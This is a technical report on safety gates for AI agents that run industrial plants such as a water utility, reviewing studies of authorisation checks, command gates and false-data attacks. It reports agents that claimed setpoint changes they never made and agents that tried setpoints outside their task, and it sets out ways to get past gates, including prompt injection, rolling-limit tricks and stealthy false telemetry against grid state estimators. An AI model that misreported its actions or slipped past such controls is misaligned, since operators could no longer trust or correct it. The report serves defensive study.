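An error rate of 5 percent would be serious in a busy plant. At 10,000 requests a day, it would mean 500 wrong decisions. With only 160 test requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 percent, or 200 to 1,000 wrong decisions a day. The number of errors also depends on the mix of requests. Nearly all requests in a plant are legitimate, and the system refused 5 of the 80 legitimate test requests, or 6.25 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 625 of every 10,000. It also allowed about 1 in 27 of the bad requests, so an attacker who could keep trying might soon succeed.

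The prototype's best rate was 0.61 requests a minute, so it would take more than 11 days to process 10,000 requests. The fixed rules would take about 7 seconds. The prototype ran without a graphics processor, and better hardware would probably make it much faster.

The test set was also easy. The good requests had valid certificates, up-to-date software and no suspicious sessions, while the bad ones had faults such as failed logins or missing updates. Roy and colleagues argue that a language model can assess new kinds of attack that no rule covers, but fixed rules scored perfectly on this test, so it contained no such attacks. They also did not test prompt injection, although each specialist reads the request and the retrieved policies as part of its prompt. Because the specialists share a model, an injection that deceives one may also deceive the others. In the simulated nuclear control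 room, a safety adviser running on the same model as its team approved many requests from false authorities.

Another claimed advantage is that staff can change the system's decisions by editing a policy document, without writing and deploying new rules. In a plant this is a drawback, because CISA and its partners want every change to access policy to go through engineering and safety reviews. The written explanation of each decision is more useful, but a model could write one after fixed rules made the decision.

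### What a deterministic rule guarantees

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that a language model should never make the authorisation decision. They reason that an attacker's text can influence any model that reads it, including a second model that guards the first. Training may make successful attacks rarer but cannot rule them out.

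They propose that the model only suggest actions, from a finite list with defined parameters. A deterministic function, which always gives the same answer to the same input, then decides:

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny

The context includes the requester's identity and the current session. If the answer is "allow", trusted software turns the suggestion into a real command. The utility's gateway works in much the same way.

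Their theorem states that if the function is deterministic, contains no language model, is correctly implemented and checks every action, then the model's output cannot cause any action that is missing from the list or that the function denies. For example, a hijacked agent could repeatedly propose changing the alarm limits, but no change would be made. The result follows almost directly from its conditions, so the practical work is meeting them. Checking every action is the hardest condition to meet in a plant, because a forgotten network route to an old PLC would bypass the function.

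The theorem also leaves several kinds of harm uncovered:

- **Permitted actions:** Bhattarai and Vu point out that a user with permission to send email can still send something harmful. Similarly, the utility's agent may choose a permitted start time that lets the reservoir run empty.
- **Wrong rules:** If an engineer adds the wrong tag to the list, the function will allow writes to it every time.
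- **False context:** The function may decide correctly on the basis of a false record, such as one showing that a pump is in service when it is not.

The paper contains no experiments but proposes targets for future tests: no forbidden actions carried out, a median decision time below 50 milliseconds and fewer than 5 percent of legitimate actions blocked. At 10,000 legitimate requests a day, the last target would permit almost 500 wrong refusals a day. Because a fixed rule makes the same mistake each time, an engineer can find the rule responsible and correct it, but an attacker who finds a gap in the rules can also keep using it until someone closes it.

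For the utility, the evidence favours fixed rules for every write. A language model could still draft rules for engineers to review, or explain a refusal to the operator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. The utility could add one after the fixed rules and let it refuse the scheduling agent's requests, but not approve anything the rules deny. An attacker who hijacked this second agent could at worst block the scheduling agent, and the pumps would continue on the PLC's own schedule.

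## Checking commands before they reach the equipment

The gateway can confirm that the water utility's agent is allowed to set pump 1 to start at 04:30, but it cannot check whether that time is safe. Checking safety requires a command gate, which allows or blocks each command based on fixed rules or a prediction of the command's effect.

### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. A new controller may perform better than the old one but be too complex to verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues described in 1998, the complex controller runs the process while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the process reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Only the monitor and the simple controller have to be correct. Engineers now call this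 general approach runtime assurance, and Rosenthal describes the gate in his distillation study as part of that tradition.

The idea also has roots in computer security. Bhattarai and Vu call their deterministic authorisation check the "Command Gate" and trace it to the reference monitor, a 1970s design in which a small trusted component checks every access an untrusted program attempts. An authorisation check cannot prevent harm from permitted actions, so a plant also needs a check that compares each action with physical limits.

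An agent that changes setpoints every few minutes is easier to guard than a controller that acts many times a second, because the gate can usually reject the agent's command and leave the process to its conventional controls.

### Building the gate in layers

The simplest checks need only the requested value and a record of recent changes. Each further layer catches something that the earlier ones miss.

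| Layer | Example at the utility | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tags | The agent may write only the pump times and the chlorine trim | A harmful value in a permitted tag |
| Absolute limits | The dose has a fixed maximum and minimum | A value that is within limits but wrong for the conditions |
| Step limit | One command may change the dose only slightly | Many small steps in quick succession |
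| Hourly limit | All changes within any 60 minutes count together | A slow drift over a day or more |
| Waiting time | A pump must run for 30 minutes before it stops | A harmful schedule with few changes |
| Read-back | The gate reads the tag again after writing | The PLC holds the right number, but the pump does not respond |
| Prediction | A plant model calculates the future reservoir level | The model is wrong |
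| Human approval | An operator confirms unusual changes | The operator approves out of habit |
| Safety system | A float switch stops the pumps at a high level | Hazards its designers did not foresee |

If the hourly limit resets on the hour, the agent can make a full hour's change at 09:59 and another at 10:01. A rolling 60-minute window prevents this. The gate should also total increases and decreases separately. If they cancel out, an agent could swing a setpoint back and forth all day without using up its allowance.

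### What a safety layer refused on a real plant

The air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep* had most of these layers. Its software checked each command in a fixed order:

1. The tag had to be on the list for that run.
2. The value had to be within the permitted range.
3. No person could have written to the plant recently.
4. The change had to meet the plant's rules for automated changes: absolute limits, step size, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time.

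If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and recorded the result. It also recorded refused commands. The third check stops an agent from undoing a change that an operator has just made, but it was never needed because no operator changed anything in the plant during the trials.

Over 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25 of them (41 percent):

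| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not permitted in that run | 15 |
| Cumulative change limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

No attacker was involved. In 11 of the 15 refusals for the wrong setpoint, the agent tried to change the chilled-water temperature because the plant information in its prompt advised adjusting it together with the supply air. This was sound engineering advice, but following it took the agents beyond the limits of their task. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they could change. A utility that tells its agent this should see fewer refusals of this kind.

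The cumulative limit shows how a task and a gate can conflict. In one task, the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply air, so the agent needed to raise the supply-air setpoint by 3 to 4 °C, but the cumulative limit was 3 °C. The agent could still reach the accepted band, which began at 0.3 °C of warming, but in one run it kept requesting further increases until five refusals in a row ended the trial. Engineers can find such conflicts with a short calculation before they connect the agent.

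Even with the limits, the agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs. But in at least four runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. One agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with read-back values. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. To find out what an agent did, operators should therefore check the gate's log rather than ask the agent.

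### Predicting the effect of a command

The gate cannot use fixed limits to determine whether 04:30 is a safe time to start pump 1, because that depends on the state of the reservoir. It needs a plant model, a simulation of the equipment that predicts what a command will do. Suppose the reservoir holds 3,000 cubic metres at 21:00, no pump runs until 04:30, and engineers want at least 1,000 cubic metres in reserve.

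| Demand, cubic metres an hour | Reservoir at 04:30 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,500 cubic metres |
| 300 | 750 cubic metres |
| 500 | Empty since 03:00 |

At the usual night-time demand of 200, the command is safe. If the gate checks the command against a demand of 300, it must refuse, because the reserve would run out after 6 hours and 40 minutes, at 03:40. The gate should use a cautious figure set by engineers rather than the agent's own forecast, which may have caused the bad schedule.

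Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built a gate of this kind for electricity grids. The agent has no credentials for the equipment and can only propose one of a few actions: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off some customers' supply or do nothing. The gate releases an action *a* in the present state *x* only if

the command is well formed, and f(x, a) ∈ S

where f is the grid model's prediction of the next state and S is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the network is still in one piece, every line and generator is within its rating, and the amount of disconnected load is within limits. If an action fails the test, the gate does nothing, lists the limits that the action would break and refers the matter to a person.

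The test network was a standard model with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. Rafy used a random program instead of a language model to propose actions. It chose an unsafe action with a probability of 84 percent in simulated attacks and 6 percent otherwise. All the gates compared received the same proposals.

| Check | Unsafe actions released in 500 simulated attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
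| Command format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe action was a well-formed command. TwinGridShield also refused no safe actions. It made 95 percent of its decisions in less than half a millisecond, though the test used a much smaller model than a real grid would need.

The zero confirms only that the software applied its own rule correctly, because the experiment used the same grid model to define unsafe actions and to decide which ones to block. Rafy makes this point himself and treats a second experiment as the main one. In that experiment, the gate kept its original model while the true grid differed from it. The table shows the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate approved.

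| Size of error | Loads differ from the measurements by up to this much | True line ratings are lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the load measurements partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low, but optimistic line ratings all make lines look safer than they are. If the model rates a line at 100 megawatts and the line can carry only 80, the gate will approve an action that puts 90 megawatts on it.

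The test ratings were also artificial. Rafy set each one at 1.35 times the line's normal flow or at 25 megawatts, whichever was higher. On lines rated at 1.35 times normal flow, a 20 percent error left a margin of only 8 percent above that flow (1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08). A network with more spare capacity might do better. Someone at the plant still has to check the ratings in the model against the actual equipment, including any that has aged or been repaired. If engineers doubt the ratings, they can have the gate use only 80 percent of each. The gate would then refuse some safe actions, but Rafy did not measure how many.

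His model also leaves out voltage, fast dynamics and failures that spread from line to line. It considers one action at a time.

### When the plant is already outside its limits

A rule that releases only commands leading to a safe state can block the commands needed to recover from an unsafe one. Suppose the utility's reservoir has already fallen to 800 cubic metres, below the reserve of 1,000. Starting both pumps adds 400 cubic metres an hour, so the level stays too low for half an hour. A gate that checks the state predicted ten minutes ahead would block the command to start the pumps, because the reservoir would still be below the reserve.

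*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on a small simulated distribution network with overloaded lines. Removing the overloads took several actions, so the network was still overloaded after the first. A gate that allowed only actions with a fully safe result blocked every first step, and the network recovered in none of 21 runs.

One remedy is to add up all the overloads and admit an action unless it raises the total by more than a small allowance. But the total can fall while one line gets much worse. If two lines each have an overload of 10 and an action changes these to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, although the first line may now fail. Gates of this type recovered at most 9 of the 21 runs, because they often admitted an early action that looked helpful but led to a dead end.

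SiLR instead tries each action on a copy of the simulator and admits it under two conditions:

- No line that was within its limit becomes overloaded.
- No overloaded line gets more than 5 percent worse, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.

It recovered all 21 runs. On a wider set of 24 situations, with five runs each, the rules compared as follows:

| Rule for admitting an action | Runs recovered, out of 120 |
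|---|---|
| The result must be fully safe | 0 |
| The total overload must not rise by more than 5% | 96 |
| No new line may become overloaded | 113 |
| SiLR (both conditions) | 120 |

Forbidding new overloads accounts for most of the recovery, but the limit on each line matters more under attack. In 120 cases designed to concentrate the overload on one line, the rule on total overload allowed the harmful action 43 times, the rule against new overloads allowed it 11 times, and SiLR never allowed it.

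Zhou and colleagues also let an attacker control the agent's instructions and everything it read. Some attacks gave the agent false orders, some told it all readings were normal, and some told it to stall. None of the 60 attack episodes succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

However, an attack counted as a success only if it left the network worse off than if nobody had acted, or got the system to report a recovery while lines were still overloaded. Wasting time did not count, although a line that stays overloaded can overheat and fail. The attacker also could not tamper with the simulator, which predicted the network's behaviour perfectly because it was also the network under test. The optimistic ratings in Rafy's second experiment are a better guide to what happens when the simulator and the network differ.

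The 5 percent allowance applies to each step, so the increases can compound, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Over the eight steps of an episode, an overload could grow by a factor of 1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48 and still pass the check at every step. An operator could catch this by also comparing each line's overload with its overload at the start.

### A target that sits on a limit

Rosenthal's gate for the distillation column simulates further ahead. Whenever the agent proposes new purity targets, the gate copies the simulated column's state, runs it forward 30 minutes under those targets and checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the run breaks any limit, the gate keeps the last targets it accepted and logs which limit was broken and by how much.

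The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. It blocked 534 of those because the target purity of the top product and the gate's upper limit for it both happened to be set at 99 percent. After most disturbances, the column settled above its target, by at most 0.063 percentage points, and the gate counted this as a breach.

At one operating point, the agent's first proposal was the original target. The gate predicted a breach within six seconds and rejected the proposal. There was no earlier accepted target to keep, so all 50 runs at this point ended before the disturbance began. The agent had performed well at this operating point without the gate.

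The 590 blocks had three different outcomes:

- 318 replaced a poor proposal with the original target.
- 221 replaced the original target with itself, so nothing changed.
- 51 ended the run.

The gate often stopped a bad proposal for an unrelated reason. At least 262 of the 318 useful corrections happened because of the coincidence, since only 56 blocks had any other cause.

Rosenthal concludes that engineers need to design the targets, the limits and the gate's rules together. He first recommends moving the target inside the limit by more than the column's usual overshoot. A target of 98.9 percent would leave a margin of 0.1 percentage points, more than the largest overshoot in the tests. He has not tested this change. With the new target, many of the agent's poor proposals would probably no longer break a limit, so the gate would let them through. To stop them, the gate would need a separate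 rule that the agent may not move the target away from the specification without an operator's consent.

The utility could make the same mistake with its reservoir. If the gate's upper limit is 4,600 cubic metres and the agent aims to fill the reservoir to exactly 4,600, a slight drop in demand will make the gate reject an otherwise good schedule. Aiming for 4,400 would avoid most of these rejections.

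### How permitted commands add up to harm

Suppose the only limit on the utility's chlorine dose is a maximum change of 0.1 milligrams per litre (mg/L) an hour. The dose is now 0.8 mg/L. A hijacked agent that raises it as fast as the gate allows needs (4.0 − 0.8) / 0.1 = 32 hours to reach 4.0 mg/L. Whether anyone notices in time depends on how often the utility checks the water:

| Time between checks | Largest rise between checks | Dose at the next check |
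|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1 mg/L | 0.9 mg/L |
| 4 hours | 0.4 mg/L | 1.2 mg/L |
| 24 hours | 2.4 mg/L | 3.2 mg/L |
| 48 hours | 4.8 mg/L | 5.6 mg/L |

Staff could see the trend long before it became dangerous with hourly checks, but if the utility sampled only once a day, the dose could quadruple before the first warning, leaving only 8 hours to respond.

The US federal limit for chlorine in drinking water, 4.0 mg/L, is a poor choice for an alarm. It applies to the average over a year, so a utility could exceed it for days without breaking the rule. It also applies to the residual, the chlorine left in the water after some has reacted with impurities. According to NHMRC's *Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, part of Australia's national drinking-water guidance, the residual rather than the dose determines how well chlorination works. Companion guidance, NHMRC's *Chlorination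 as a critical control point*, therefore has utilities monitor the residual, the flow and the dose, and set critical limits.

The hourly limit on dose changes protects far less against too little chlorine, which can let disease-causing organisms survive, than against too much. If impurities use up 0.3 mg/L, a dose of 0.8 mg/L leaves a residual of 0.5. US rules for water from rivers and lakes require a residual of at least 0.2 mg/L where the water enters the network, and do not let it stay lower for more than four hours. An agent that lowered the dose by 0.1 mg/L an hour would bring the residual down to 0.2 in 3 hours, but would need 35 hours to raise it to 4.0 at the same rate.

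An absolute limit prevents drift in both directions. If the agent must keep the dose within 0.2 mg/L of 0.8 mg/L, the residual stays between 0.3 and 0.7 mg/L, however many commands the agent sends. Engineers have to set the midpoint. If the gate measured the 0.2 mg/L from the last accepted dose, the agent could move the midpoint with every command and the drift would continue.

The distillation column had this problem when the agent's targets followed the drifting purity. The first few steps passed all nine checks because each was harmless over the next 30 minutes. The gate intervened only when the column was close to a limit, and then kept the last accepted target, which had already drifted. The gate still prevented the worst outcomes. In the most affected case, it reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.486, but the column did not return to specification within the hour. A better fallback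 for the utility would be the dose set by the conventional controller.

A permitted command can also leave the plant in a state where the normal remedy causes harm. *RISK* (2026), an audit of control systems for states in which recovery comes too late, includes a case from reverse osmosis, which cleans water by forcing it through a membrane. A change in feed pressure within the permitted range raises the pressure difference across the membrane to 1.85 bar, below its limit of 2.3 bar. The plant's standard response is to lower the feed pressure and flush the membrane. The flush briefly increases the flow to about 1.4 times normal, and about four seconds later the pressure difference reaches 2.35 bar, just over the limit. A gate that only checked the original command against its limits would have approved it. To catch such cases, the plant model must also simulate the recovery.

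### Asking a person to approve

Human approval suits commands that are rare, hard to undo and slow enough to leave time for thought, such as a change to tomorrow's pump schedule. Approval also helps where the plant model is weak, since an operator may know that a valve sticks or that a festival will increase demand.

Workload limits how much a person can check. An agent that proposes new targets every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day, and reviewing them all at one minute each would take almost five hours. If the gate referred only the proposals it blocked, at the rate in the distillation tests, the operator would receive about 92 a day, or one every 16 minutes. Most of these would come from the target set right at a limit, and without them about 9 a day would remain. The tests were mostly disturbances, so a steady plant should produce fewer blocked proposals, but the comparison shows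 that a badly placed limit also wastes the operator's attention.

The effect of habit on approvals is harder to measure. Suppose the utility's agent sends ten changes a day for approval and one in a thousand is harmful. The operator would see a harmful one about every 100 days, after approving roughly a thousand good ones. Rafy notes that repeated suggestions can create automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. He did not test his gate with human operators, and neither did Zhou and colleagues. In the simulated nuclear control room, a script stood in for the human approver. These studies therefore do not show how many harmful commands a tired operator would catch.

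The utility can at least make careful approval easier. The screen should show the old value, the new value and the predicted effect, all supplied by the gate. The agent's explanation should come second, if at all. A hijacked agent can write a convincing one, and the air-handling agents sometimes described changes that never happened. An approval should cover one exact command and expire after a few minutes. If nobody responds to the approval request, the gate should refuse the command.

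Supervisors could also slip in an occasional harmful proposal, which the gate would block even if the operator approved it. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to keep baggage screeners alert. The utility could use the results to measure how often its own operators miss a bad command.

An operator's approval should not override the absolute limits. If an operator could approve a chlorine dose of 3 mg/L with one click, an attacker would only have to persuade the operator. Changing a limit should go through the plant's formal change procedure.

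### The safety system behind the gate

The gate is networked software that may contain errors or rely on the same false data as the agent, so the plant still needs protection that works without the gate. For the reservoir, the float switch from the threat model provides that protection.

Protection against a chlorine overdose takes more care. A separate chlorine analyser, wired directly to the dosing pump and out of the agent's reach, can stop the pump at a fixed concentration. This is better than relying on a small pump to limit the dose, because the concentration a pump can produce rises as demand falls. A pump that can supply at most 1,000 grams an hour adds no more than 2 mg/L when the town uses 500 cubic metres an hour, but it could add 5 mg/L at night, when demand falls to 200.

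Stopping the pump would then leave the town with undisinfected water, so the cut-off should also start a small standby pump that delivers a fixed, low dose of disinfectant.

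## False measurements that mislead both agent and check

A command gate predicts a command's effect from the plant's current state, which it infers only from measurements and records. If these are false, the prediction will be false too, as in path 3 of the water utility's threat table, where an attacker falsifies the level signal.

Suppose the sensor reads 4,500 cubic metres at 21:00, but the reservoir holds only 2,100. To save money, the agent proposes leaving the pumps off until 04:30. The gate assumes a cautious demand of 300 cubic metres an hour and predicts that 4,500 − 7.5 × 300 = 2,250 cubic metres will remain at 04:30. It approves the plan because this is well above the reserve of 1,000. At that demand, the reservoir would be empty by 04:00, and the low-level alarm would stay silent because it uses the same signal.

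Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calls it a shared-evidence failure when the gate approves an unsafe command because it relies on the same false data as the agent. Other work on gates mostly assumes that the gate's data is accurate. Neither Rafy's guarantee nor the attack tests by Zhou and colleagues cover false data that reaches the gate. *GridAnchor* (2026) notes that predictive safety filters, which adjust a learned controller's actions to keep them within limits, also rely on the state and forecasts they receive.

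### How an operator estimates the state of a grid

Xia's study concerns solar power on a distribution grid, the local network that delivers electricity to homes and businesses. Solar units raise the voltage where they feed power in. The study uses a US standard that keeps voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. When the voltage gets too high, the operator caps the output of some units. The operator may later receive a request to let a group of units export more, and has to judge whether the voltage would stay below the 1.05 limit.

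The operator measures only a few points directly through SCADA. The solar units report their own output and voltage, usually through a vendor's cloud service, and forecasts stand in for the demand that nobody measures. State estimation combines all this with a model of the network to calculate the most likely voltage everywhere. Near a given operating point, the relationship is approximately

z = Hx + e

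where z is the list of measurements, x the unknown state, H the network model and e the measurement errors. The estimator gives accurate measurements more weight. If W holds the weights, the estimate is

x̂ = Kz, with K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

K is called the gain, and it determines how far each measurement moves the estimate. The difference between a measurement and the value the estimate implies for it is its residual:

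r = z − Hx̂ = Sz, with S = I − HK

Bad-data tests look for large residuals. One test divides each residual by the measurement's typical error, squares the results, adds them up, and raises an alarm if the sum passes a threshold. Another looks at the largest residual. Both work well against a broken sensor whose readings don't match those of its neighbours.

### How false telemetry passes the tests

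If an attacker adds false values a to the measurements, the estimate changes by Ka and the residuals change by Sa. The attacker therefore looks for values of a that make Ka large and Sa small.

Suppose the operator has two sources for the power at one point in the grid: telemetry with a typical error of 1 kW and a forecast with a typical error of 30 kW. Both give a value of 50 kW. The estimator gives the telemetry 900 times the weight of the forecast. An attacker then raises the telemetry value to 70 kW.

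| | Telemetry | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 70 kW | 50 kW |
| Share of the estimate | 900/901 | 1/901 |
| Residual (estimate is 69.98 kW) | 0.02 kW | −19.98 kW |
| Residual divided by typical error | 0.02 | −0.67 |

The estimate has moved by almost the full 20 kW, but the sum of squares is only 0.02² + 0.67² = 0.44, far below the alarm threshold of about 6.6 for a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The test misses the false reading because there is nothing accurate to compare it with. If a second telemetry reading with a 1 kW error had replaced the forecast, the estimate would be 60 kW, both residuals would be 10 kW, and the sum would be 200.

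With control of enough meters, an attacker can leave the residuals completely unchanged. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed this by choosing a = Hc, where c is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old one. In their simulations of a transmission grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted a specific error in one value usually needed to control only 10 meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must also know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to obtain.

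Distribution grids are easier targets in that they have so few accurate meters. In Xia's simulated grid, falsifying a solar unit's reported output by 100 kW typically left only about 1 kW in that reading's own residual.

### An ordinary gate under attack

Xia built two models of a standard test grid with 123 connection points and added 26 solar systems. One model stood in for the real grid, and its true state was hidden from the operator's side. The other was the operator's plant model, with its own estimator and bad-data tests. All 1,654 test cases were deliberately close to the limit. Safe requests would have raised the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

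The attacker controlled all the telemetry from the solar units and knew the operator's model and measurements, but could not alter SCADA readings or customers' smart meters. Control of the telemetry is plausible because in 2025 security researchers disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major solar vendors. Complete knowledge of the operator's model is a stronger assumption.

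During the attack, a gate that combined the plant model with bad-data tests approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests. It would have rejected 99 percent of them otherwise. In the standard version of the attack, the sum of squared residuals typically rose by only 0.9, and a rise of about 30 was needed to trigger the alarm.

### A gate with evidence of its own

Xia's alternative, the independent-evidence gate, also reads smart meters near the solar units before it approves a request. It follows three rules:

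1. Use the independent reading to recheck whether the command is safe, not to check whether the estimate looks right.
2. Choose the meters, and predict the command's effect, from information the attacker cannot change.
3. If the records may be wrong, apply a small part of the command first and see whether the grid responds as predicted.

Under the first rule, the gate approves a request only if every chosen meter satisfies

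y + Δv ≤ 1.05 + τ

where y is the meter's voltage reading, Δv is the rise that the plant model predicts there, and τ is an optional tolerance, which the main tests set to zero.

Suppose the true voltage at one meter is 1.046 and the request would raise it by 0.009, to an unsafe 1.055. The attacker has lowered the estimate to 1.038, so the ordinary gate calculates 1.038 + 0.009 = 1.047 and approves the request. The new gate uses the smart meter's reading, which has a small error and is 1.045. It calculates 1.045 + 0.009 = 1.054 and refuses.

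A gate that only compared the meter with the estimate might have missed the attack. The two differ by 0.007, just over twice the meter's typical error of about 0.003, so the difference could be due to chance. In the tests, this comparison alone let 58 percent of unsafe requests through.

Even with this inequality, the gate could approve a request that takes the voltage to 1.054 if the meter reads 0.003 too low and the real rise is 0.001 more than predicted. That error is bounded, however, and does not grow with the size of the attacker's lie.

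The second rule matters because Xia's gate reads only four meters per request. The gate picks the points with the largest predicted voltage rise. If it picked those with the highest estimated voltage, an attacker could lower the estimate at the worst point and keep the gate from reading that meter. When Xia ranked the points by estimated voltage, unsafe approvals rose from 3.2 to 15 percent.

For the third rule, the gate applies a quarter or half of the request and reads the meters again. If half the request should raise the voltage by 0.0045 but raises it by 0.007, the plant model is wrong. A constant meter error cancels out because the gate uses only the change in the readings.

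| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with the limit lowered by 0.005 | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with the limit lowered by 0.01 | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading of the solar telemetry, compared with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters used to recheck safety | 3.2% | 21% |
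| Independent-evidence gate with all three rules | 3.1% | 22% |

A stricter limit was a poor defence because the attacker could aim just below it. Asking the solar units again was no better, because the attacker gave the same false answer. The partial command added almost nothing against false telemetry, because false telemetry leaves the predicted rise nearly unchanged.

The new gate rejected 22 percent of the safe requests in the test, all of which were within 1 percent of the limit. Most of the rejected requests were even closer, and the gate would rarely reject a request with a comfortable margin. A utility could therefore take the extra readings only when a request is close to the limit. That would also save time, since a smart meter can take minutes to return a reading.

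Xia is the study's only author, and all the results come from a simulator that covers one grid and ignores changes over time. The 3.1 percent is based on 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate for this test could be between about 1 and 7 percent. The gap between 95 and 3.1 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but its size on a real grid would depend on how many accurate meters the operator has and which of them the attacker can reach.

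### Why the same readings helped the estimator less

Xia compared the direct check with feeding the same four smart-meter readings into the state estimator, which weighs all the evidence together. To make the comparison fair, Xia first tuned the gates on half of the cases to reject about 10 percent of safe requests, which meant loosening the new gate. On the other half, the estimator with the extra readings approved 31.9 percent of unsafe requests under attack, while the direct check approved 8.4 percent.

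The estimator treats the meters as four more measurements and weighs them against false telemetry of similar accuracy, so at the metered points they typically undid only 16 percent of the attacker's shift. In the example above, the attacker lowered the estimate by 0.008. Undoing 16 percent of that raises the estimate to about 1.039, and the gate still approves because 1.039 + 0.009 = 1.048.

The water utility could make the same mistake by averaging the false reading with one from a second level sensor that the attacker cannot reach. If the false sensor reads 4,500 cubic metres and the second reads 2,100, the average is 3,300. Subtracting 2,250 leaves 1,050, just enough for the gate to leave the pumps off. A check based on the second sensor alone would refuse because the water would run out.

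Xia closed most of the gap by giving all solar telemetry far less weight in the estimator, which cut unsafe approvals to 10.4 percent. The remaining difference from the direct check could be due to chance. For this remedy to work, the operator must decide in advance which data to distrust and then tune the weighting carefully. But when the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the units making the request, the adjusted estimator approved fewer unsafe requests than the direct check, by about 8 percentage points, because the rest of the telemetry was still accurate and useful.

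### Attacks designed for the new gate

The first attacks targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of each gate and its settings, including which meters the gate would read, but not the readings. For each request, the attacker chose the most promising of 18 candidate attacks.

This exposed a flaw in all the gates. To predict the voltage rise, the plant model added the requested increase to each unit's reported output and capped the total at the unit's maximum. Suppose a 100 kW unit is producing 20 kW and the requested increase is 80 kW. If false telemetry puts its output at 95 kW, the model predicts an increase of only 5 kW, and so almost no voltage rise. The smart meter measures the true present voltage, but the gate adds far too small a rise to it.

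The repair was to start the prediction from the cap that the operator itself had set, which the attacker cannot falsify. Xia tested the gates before and after the repair on new cases, 143 of them unsafe:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-evidence gate | 87% | 20% |
| Smart meters fed into the estimator | 98% | 78% |
| Same, with less weight on solar telemetry | 98% | 36% |

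The 20 percent that still passed is a more realistic figure for a determined attacker than 3.1 percent. On the same new cases, the original attack got 11 percent past the repaired gate, so the attacker's adaptation accounts for nearly half of the 20. The adaptation worked by slightly distorting the predicted rise, for instance by exploiting the points where inverters change how they respond to voltage. Xia had expected at least 90 percent of these attacks to distort the rise by no more than 0.2 percent of nominal voltage, but only 71 percent stayed within that limit.

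Most of the requests that passed would have broken the limit only slightly. Among requests that would have exceeded it by more than 0.5 percent, the attacker got 1.7 percent past the new gate and 43 percent past the estimator with extra readings. But there were only 39 such requests, and an attacker who tried options beyond the 18 candidates might do better.

### Errors in the utility's own records

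Wrong data can mislead both the agent and the check even without an attacker. Distribution grids carry power on three sets of wires, called phases, and a small solar unit usually connects to only one. Utilities' records of which unit is on which phase are often wrong. If the plant model lists a unit on phase A but it is on phase B, the model predicts the unit's voltage rise on the wrong phase.

| Error in the records | Ordinary gate: unsafe requests approved | Independent-evidence gate |
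|---|---|---|
| Solar unit listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line's impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's automatic voltage control off but listed as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |

Bad-data tests caught larger errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position. In these cases, no gate with the tests approved an unsafe request, but the ordinary gate also rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record.

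The wrong phase is the hardest error to catch because the utility's records also determine which phase each meter belongs to, so the gate may be reading the wrong meters. Adding the partial command, a quarter of the request, to the meter check cut unsafe approvals from 28 to 12 percent. In many of the remaining cases, the voltage changed too little to stand out from the meters' noise. A larger partial command would make the change easier to detect but could itself push the voltage over the limit.

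Whether evidence counts as independent therefore depends on the threat. If an attacker controls the solar telemetry, a second reading of it is worthless, but if the only fault is in the records, a second reading is nearly as good as a smart meter. For each important check, the water utility should list the sensors, networks and records that both the agent and the gate depend on. A second water-level sensor adds little if it uses the same PLC as the first, or if both rely on the same wrong figure for the size of the reservoir.

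### What Claude models did with the same evidence

Xia expected language-model agents to fail the same way as the ordinary gate, because their tools show them the same false estimate. Xia tested this by having Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each decide on export requests. Their tools could run the estimator, predict an action's effect, read up to 12 smart meters and try part of a request. Each tool labelled the source of its data.

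The agents did better than expected. They read smart meters in 89 to 100 percent of cases without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request. Across two versions of the attack, none of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests led to a violation. A simple script that relied on the estimate approved all of the same requests.

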